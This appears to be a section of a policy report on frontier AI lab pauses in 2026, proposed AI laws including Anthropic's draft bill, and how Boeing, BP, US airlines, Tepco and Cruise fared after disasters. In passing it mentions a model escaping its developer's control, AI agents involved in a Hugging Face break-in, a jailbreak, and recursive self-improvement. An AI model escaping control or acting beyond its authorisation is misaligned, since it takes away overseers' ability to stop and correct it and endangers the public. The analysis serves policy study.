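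General releases of new frontier models are also on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno noted that the company had released two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month.

Not all the other labs slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

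Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If every American lab had paused for the same six weeks while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the country would have lost only an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. Fear of American competitors therefore explains a lab's reluctance to pause better than the race with China does.

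These pauses were much easier to survive than a stop after a disaster would be, because the labs could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI's annual revenue rate stayed flat through November, though competition from Anthropic may explain that equally well.

### The essays of 30 November

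Both leading labs published essays that day asking for limits on the whole industry. Amodei's is the more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test it.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to employees'.
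4. A new frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successors.
5. The government can block a model whose abilities have passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The fourth is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants in law. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. This is Amodei's argument for a law, and it is also a reason to doubt that voluntary rules would ever be strict enough.

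The company has gone further on the third. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had this kind of access since mid-October. The Associated Press notes that companies can still limit what such evaluators see or end the arrangement.

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American labs can be more careful. He accepts the race argument but uses it to support slower development at home. According to InfoCom, he would also let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

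OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, is vaguer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence and would require proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. They do not quantify the limits or say who would enforce them.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says OpenAI will publish its own progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity alone would be a poor test of danger, because two models could predict text equally well and have very different safeguards.

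### Would binding rules favor the largest labs?

Sacks thinks these proposals would help the companies making them. In September he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. In a post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he called the two companies a duopoly and told them to stop asking for an approval process "that supersedes product liability". He had earlier compared a federal testing body to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses.

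On 30 November Sacks made a narrower objection, to a proposed rule covering any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the rule would burden smaller developers. Leading models take about 100 times as many operations to train.

He has a point about fixed costs. A $5 million audit, for example, would be trivial for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by raising the threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10²⁶ operations, and Utah's bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. The waiting period would apply to the leading companies and might help smaller ones catch up.

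Sacks's complaint about liability is a fair criticism of proposals like Liccardo's, but it doesn't apply to Amodei's November proposal, which leaves companies open to lawsuits. Sacks's suspicion of the labs' influence is harder to answer, because Anthropic has not only published principles but also drafted a bill for Congress.

Others think the labs are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for a federal agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order shutdowns.

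### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying a Politico report, says the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or of causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only the federal district court in Washington could order a model stopped.

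The figures and the three causes closely match the definition of a catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported. In that law they mainly determine which risks a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic would make them a condition for stopping a model.

The threshold concerns future risk, so the government could act before 50 people died, for example against a model that was about to help someone release a dangerous virus. But the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified, unless officials could show that the same agents were about to do something far worse. The June jailbreak probably would not have qualified either, if Anthropic was right that it had exposed only minor, known flaws.

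As Truthout describes it, the bill would not let the government stop a model that killed people without a weapon, a cyberattack or any loss of control. A medical model that made the same dosing error in hundreds of hospitals could kill far more than 50 people this way. Victims could still sue, and medical regulators might have their own powers.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before taking a model offline. The bill that senators are negotiating would let the government act first and leave the company to challenge the decision in court. If all of Anthropic's models were offline for a 30-day court fight, the company would lose about $6.7 billion in revenue at its October rate. Under Anthropic's draft, it would keep that revenue, but the public would bear the danger while the judge decided.

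This would protect a lab most in the first weeks after a disaster, when investigators might not know which system was responsible. Commerce could struggle to prove an imminent risk, and the lab could keep selling. Once the evidence was clear, the bill would protect the lab much less. The choice of court might not favor labs either, since appeals from that court go to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in September.

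How much the draft would protect labs depends largely on whether the new procedure would replace the government's other powers. If the Commerce Department could still use export controls as it did in June, the draft would add little protection. If Congress made the court the only route, labs would be strongly protected against sudden orders.

Independent evaluators working under the Commerce Department would judge whether a model met the conditions for a stop. The labs could end up paying the evaluators' salaries, which would give the evaluators a reason to be lenient.

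Anthropic says the bill contains sensible policies that it has openly advocated since June. The bill would expose labs to a new kind of lawsuit but protect their schedules from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. The reported terms include no cap on damages and no public money, so a lab that caused a disaster would still have to pay for it.

### From incidents to a disaster

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden harm that pushes an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy is most likely to change when a recognized problem, a prepared solution and favorable politics come together. These openings tend to close quickly.

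Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time.

The Hugging Face break-in meets only part of this definition. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. But few people outside the company felt any effect, and the public learned about it in stages over six weeks. A disaster that killed thousands of people in one city would meet every condition within hours.

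An event can change policy without killing anyone. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and pictures of oil-covered animals spread around the world. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, with no votes against the final bill, and the states kept their stricter laws. If Congress reacted the same way to an AI disaster, it could leave stricter state AI laws in place when the labs most wanted federal law to override them.

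The AI incidents produced no comparable pictures. According to the Associated Press, Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. The engineer's warning may have drawn Trump's attention as much as the break-ins did.

Birkland also found that events alone are not enough to change policy. Earthquakes led to more policy change than hurricanes because organized groups of scientists and engineers were ready to push for it. AI safety already has such groups, and they have bills ready.

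The incidents are a fairly good guide to who would act after a disaster. The labs would probably move first, several federal offices would compete for control, and states would go to court. It is hard to predict from the incidents how severe the response would be. Lawmakers who were content with voluntary promises in September might vote for a shutdown within days of a disaster, and they would probably start with pending bills. Several of those bills would let the government stop a model, and few would reduce a lab's liability to victims.

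## How private firms in strategic industries fared after earlier disasters

Private companies have caused disasters in industries their governments needed, and they fared very differently afterward. Boeing still builds airliners and fighter jets after two crashes that killed 346 people, while the robotaxi company Cruise closed after a nonfatal accident.

### Are private firms a better comparison than NASA?

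Private firms have the same financial weaknesses as frontier labs, including customers who can leave and owners who can give up. We can learn little about these weaknesses from Apollo 1 and Challenger. Cases involving private firms also show how officials behave when they did not commission the product and share less of the blame for it.

AI labs differ from these firms in ways that weaken the comparison. Airlines, oil companies and nuclear operators work under specialist regulators and decades of accident law, which AI labs mostly lack. Investigators can usually explain why a plane crashed or a well blew out, while a lab may be unable to explain its own model's behavior. The labs' main political argument is the race with China, which resembles the race to the Moon more than the market for oil.

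NASA is therefore more useful for understanding why leaders might want frontier AI to continue than for predicting whether a particular company would. Private firms are a better guide to that, and the five cases below were chosen because their outcomes differ.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a federal appeals ruling, traces both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes Boeing made to MCAS, its flight-control software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames Boeing's engineers, its secretive management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the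 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA at first defended the Boeing 737 MAX. Two days after the second crash, when more than 40 countries had stopped flying the plane, the agency's acting head said his staff had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The FAA grounded it the next day. Its *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

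The grounding lasted twenty months, about as long as Apollo's stop, and Levin (2020) called it the longest of any jetliner in American history. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the work done during that time. The agency and its advisers found seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, and testing the redesign took until August 2020. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped check the new pilot training. After lifting the grounding order in November 2020, the FAA still inspected each newly built plane individually.

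The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing far more than its penalties did. Boeing (2020) reported that its revenue fell by 24% in 2019, to $76.6 billion, and that it went from a $10.5 billion profit to a $0.6 billion loss. It delivered 380 airliners, down from 806 the year before. Its commercial aircraft division lost $13.8 billion in 2020 (Boeing, 2021), but much of that was due to the pandemic and problems with other aircraft.

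Boeing kept going because it had military work and its customers could not easily switch to another manufacturer. Its revenue from defense and space fell by only 1% in 2019, to $26.2 billion, and it still had orders for more than 5,400 airliners at the end of that year. Airbus, its only large rival, had a waiting list of several years, and an airline that switched would have had to retrain its pilots. Airbus did gain, though, and in early 2021 the consultancy AirInsight expected it to lead the market for the rest of the decade.

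The criminal case against Boeing took more than five years. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, and on the same day it agreed to postpone prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which about 70% went to its airline customers, $500 million to the victims' heirs and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021).

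Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken this agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud program. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay a second fine of $243.6 million, which brought its total fines to the legal maximum. It also promised another $444.5 million for the families, about $1.3 million for each person killed, and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programs.

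O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to reject it, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

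Prosecutors said they made a deal to spare Boeing a trial because a jury might acquit it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal. Fortune (2025) noted that a conviction could have endangered Boeing's position as a federal contractor. The government had chosen Boeing to develop its next fighter jet ten weeks before signing the agreement, while the charge was still pending, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Contract for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Platform, F-47* (2025). The timing doesn't prove that the government spared Boeing because it needed the company, but it shows that a company can win defense work while facing a serious criminal charge.

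Families can still win large sums in court. In August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If 10,000 families each won $29 million from a lab, it would owe $290 billion, more than all the cash Anthropic had after its share offering. Most families settle, though, and an average settlement would probably be much lower.

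### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for 87 days. President Barack Obama's national commission blamed BP, its contractors Transocean and Halliburton, and weak government oversight. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault.

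The government also stopped BP's competitors from drilling in deep water. In May 2010 the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt, which affected 33 exploratory wells. A company that supplied boats to the drillers sued, and a judge blocked the order in June because officials had not justified treating every rig as dangerous after one accident. Interior issued a new order in July and lifted it in October. It approved the first comparable new well in February 2011, for Noble Energy. Labs that had no part in an AI disaster might similarly sue over a general halt.

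The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million, but the cap didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and BP waived it within weeks. In June, under pressure from the White House, BP promised $20 billion for claims and suspended its dividend. A Republican congressman, Joe Barton, apologized to BP for what he called a "shakedown", then withdrew the apology the same day after his party's leaders objected.

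In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, including manslaughter and obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was flowing, and to pay $4 billion. In 2015 it reached a $20.8 billion civil settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states. BP put its total cost at about $65 billion in 2018. It survived because it sold about $38 billion of assets and the rest of its business still made money. It lost $3.7 billion in 2010 and made $25.7 billion in profit the next year.

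The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP kept its existing contracts, which mattered because it was a leading supplier of fuel to the US military. BP sued, and the British government filed a brief supporting it. The suspension ended in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside checks on its ethics and safety. Within a week, it bid for drilling leases in the Gulf again.

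So BP's main official defender was a foreign government. An American lab would have no equivalent unless another country depended on it heavily.

### US airlines after September 11

Nearly 3,000 people died when terrorists crashed four hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001. Most of the blame fell on al-Qaeda, but the 9/11 Commission also criticized the government's intelligence work and passenger screening, which was then the airlines' responsibility. The government closed American airspace that morning and began letting airliners fly again two days later.

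Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act within ten days, and President George W. Bush signed it on 22 September. It protected the airlines in three ways:

1. It offered $5 billion in grants for losses from the shutdown and the fall in travel that followed.
2. It let a new board guarantee up to $10 billion in loans.
3. It limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance.

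The act also set up a taxpayer-funded program to compensate victims. About 97% of the families of those killed accepted its money, and in doing so gave up their right to sue the airlines. The program paid about $7 billion in total. The average award for a death was around $2 million, the same as the illustrative figure used earlier for AI.

The loan board guaranteed only about $1.6 billion, much less than Congress had allowed. In December 2002 it rejected United Airlines' request for a $1.8 billion guarantee because it thought the company's business plan was unsound. United filed for bankruptcy five days later. It kept flying, but its existing shareholders lost almost all of their investment.

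The airline rescue was the most complete of the five, and would be the hardest for a lab to repeat. The airlines had contributed to the security failure, but most people saw them as victims of the attack. The government had also grounded them, which made compensation easier to justify. A lab could expect similar sympathy if a foreign power stole its model, especially if officials had approved the lab's security, but not if the lab itself lost control of the model.

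### Tepco after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people. The government has attributed one worker's death to radiation, but local authorities count more than 2,300 deaths linked to the disaster's aftermath, many among evacuees. Investigators for Japan's parliament blamed collusion between Tepco, its regulators and the government, and called the accident "profoundly manmade".

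Japanese law set no limit on Tepco's liability, whereas the American Price-Anderson system caps what nuclear operators owe. Japanese law required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security for the plant. By 2023 the government's estimate of the total cost, including compensation and cleanup, had reached ¥23.4 trillion, almost 200 times as much.

The government chose not to let Tepco fail. Tepco supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, where most households had no other supplier until 2016. In a bankruptcy, its bondholders would also have been paid before other creditors, including the accident's victims. In August 2011 parliament created a fund to advance the compensation money. The fund put ¥1 trillion into Tepco in July 2012 and took a majority of the voting rights. Tepco, other nuclear companies and ultimately their customers are repaying much of the cost over several decades.

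Tepco's shareholders kept their shares, but the shares lost most of their value. All of Japan's reactors were offline by May 2012, and Tepco did not restart one until January 2026, at a plant other than Fukushima Daiichi. By then, little more than a quarter of the country's 54 pre-disaster reactors had restarted. In the meantime, Tepco and other companies burned more gas, coal and oil.

Tepco's rescue shows that a government can save a company mainly so that someone remains to pay the victims and clean up. It also shows that saving the company doesn't make the public or regulators trust its technology.

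### Cruise after the San Francisco accident

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

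Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into the company since 2016. Cruise paid $1.5 million to federal safety regulators for leaving the dragging out of its reports, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars.

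Cruise's main competitor was Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. In March 2024, five months after the accident, California's utilities commission let Waymo extend its paid service to Los Angeles. By October, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. California could therefore stop Cruise and still have robotaxis, and no official body made a serious attempt to save Cruise.

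Cruise was already losing a lot of money, so GM might have closed it anyway, but the accident made it much harder to justify waiting for a profit. Google, Meta and SpaceX could also close their AI businesses without going bankrupt.

### The five cases compared

| | Boeing | BP | US airlines | Tepco | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt? | 346 people killed | 11 workers killed; Gulf coast polluted | Nearly 3,000 people killed | One death attributed to radiation; over 2,300 linked to the aftermath of the wider disaster | One pedestrian seriously injured |
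| Who was blamed? | Boeing and the FAA | BP, two contractors and regulators | Al-Qaeda; also intelligence and airport security | Tepco, regulators and the government | Cruise and a human driver |
| Was there another supplier? | Airbus, with a long waiting list | Yes, several | Other airlines, but all had to stop | No, for most households | Waymo |
| Who defended the firm? | The FAA, until it grounded the plane | The British government | Congress and the president | The Japanese government | No official body |
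| The technology | Continued | Continued | Continued | Continued on a much smaller scale | Continued at Waymo |
| The company | Survived | Survived after selling assets | Most survived, some through bankruptcy | Survived under state control | Closed its robotaxi business |
| Its losses | Mostly its own | Mostly its own | Partly covered and capped | Advanced by a state-backed fund | GM's, as the owner |
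| Its schedule | Twenty-month stop | Months of delay; over fifteen months without new federal contracts | Flights resumed in days; demand took years | Nearly fifteen years to restart a reactor | Never recovered |

The technology continued to be used in all five cases, but the number of deaths had little to do with whether the company survived. Boeing and Tepco survived and were hard to replace, while Cruise was easy to replace and did not survive. BP was also replaceable, but the rest of its business brought in enough income to pay for the damage. Any single airline could be replaced, but the whole industry could not, so the government supported the industry and still let United go bankrupt.

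Governments covered a large share of the losses in only two cases. The US government helped the airlines because most people blamed somebody else for the disaster. The Japanese government blamed Tepco but helped it anyway, because the victims needed compensation and Tokyo needed electricity. Neither reason applied to Boeing or BP, which had the money to cover their own losses.

Three of the companies also admitted deceiving officials. Boeing's employees misled the FAA, BP misled Congress, and Cruise filed a false report. Boeing and BP paid large sums and kept operating, but Cruise lost its permits and had nothing to sell while it tried to regain the state's trust. An AI lab caught hiding evidence would probably be treated more like Cruise if its models were its only business.

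### Why five cases are not enough

These cases can suggest an explanation but can't establish it. They were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they are not a fair sample of companies that have had disasters. There are also too few of them. Six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a competitor existed or whether the firm had other income, can combine in 64 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those. Even within one case, the conditions are hard to separate. Boeing was hard to replace, had other income and worked for the military, so its survival doesn't show which of these mattered most.

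Other cases would weaken the pattern. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, was as hard for its customers to replace as Tepco. After its equipment started a wildfire that killed 85 people in 2018, the company went bankrupt, and the state did not take it over. It came out of bankruptcy in 2020 after promising $13.5 billion to fire victims.

Terrorists bombed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. The airline had already been losing money for years, and it closed three years after the bombing without a government rescue. Even a sympathetic victim of an outside attack may therefore not get public help.

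The cases also come from two countries and span more than two decades of changing law. Being hard to replace and having other income probably help a company survive, but nobody can tell from these cases how much.

### Where AI differs

A flaw in an AI model can cause harm in many places at once. A hospital, a bank and a power company could all be using the same model on the same day, and something that triggers its flaw in one could trigger it in the others, so a disaster could come without warning. A faulty aircraft design is also copied into every plane, but the 737 MAX fleet had only 387 jets when regulators grounded it, and the two crashes were almost five months apart. Regulators had time to learn from the first crash, although they did not use it well.

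A hosted model, which runs on computers the lab owns or rents, is much easier to stop than an airliner. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, while the FAA needed airlines and governments around the world to ground the 737 MAX. The lab can also update the model for every customer at once, but it might not know whether the update removed the flaw or only stopped it from appearing in tests. Boeing could check its new software against precise requirements, and it still needed twenty months to get the 737 MAX cleared to fly again.

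Many AI customers could also switch suppliers within days, whereas an airline that canceled a Boeing order in 2019 might have waited years for an Airbus, so most stayed. Boeing's survival is therefore weak evidence that an AI lab would survive a twenty-month stop. Many AI customers are in a position closer to that of Cruise's passengers, who could open another app.

Competitors could not fully replace a large lab until they had enough spare computing power to serve its customers, and leading labs already struggle to get all the chips they want. If Anthropic or OpenAI suddenly stopped operating, the others might have to raise prices or turn customers away until they could rent the failed lab's data centers. Officials might keep the lab running for a few months to prevent that shortage, but they would have no reason to protect it once competitors had taken over its computing power.

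The largest difference between these cases and frontier AI is that model weights can be copied. The FAA knew where the 737 MAX jets were and could forbid airlines from flying them. BP eventually sealed its well. Fukushima's reactors are still dangerous, but they stay in one place. If thieves copy a model's weights or a lab publishes them, nobody can recall every copy. Bankrupting the company or banning the model would not stop criminals and foreign governments from running it.

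This could make a lab's losses worse, because new victims might keep appearing for years after the original mistake. A one-time settlement with known victims, like Boeing's fund for the crash families, would not cover them. It could also give the government a reason to keep the lab's staff together, since the people who trained the model would know its weaknesses and might be the best at building defenses against it. Japan kept Tepco in business partly because somebody had to spend decades cleaning up Fukushima. An American government could want the same help from a lab's engineers, but it could hire them without saving the lab.
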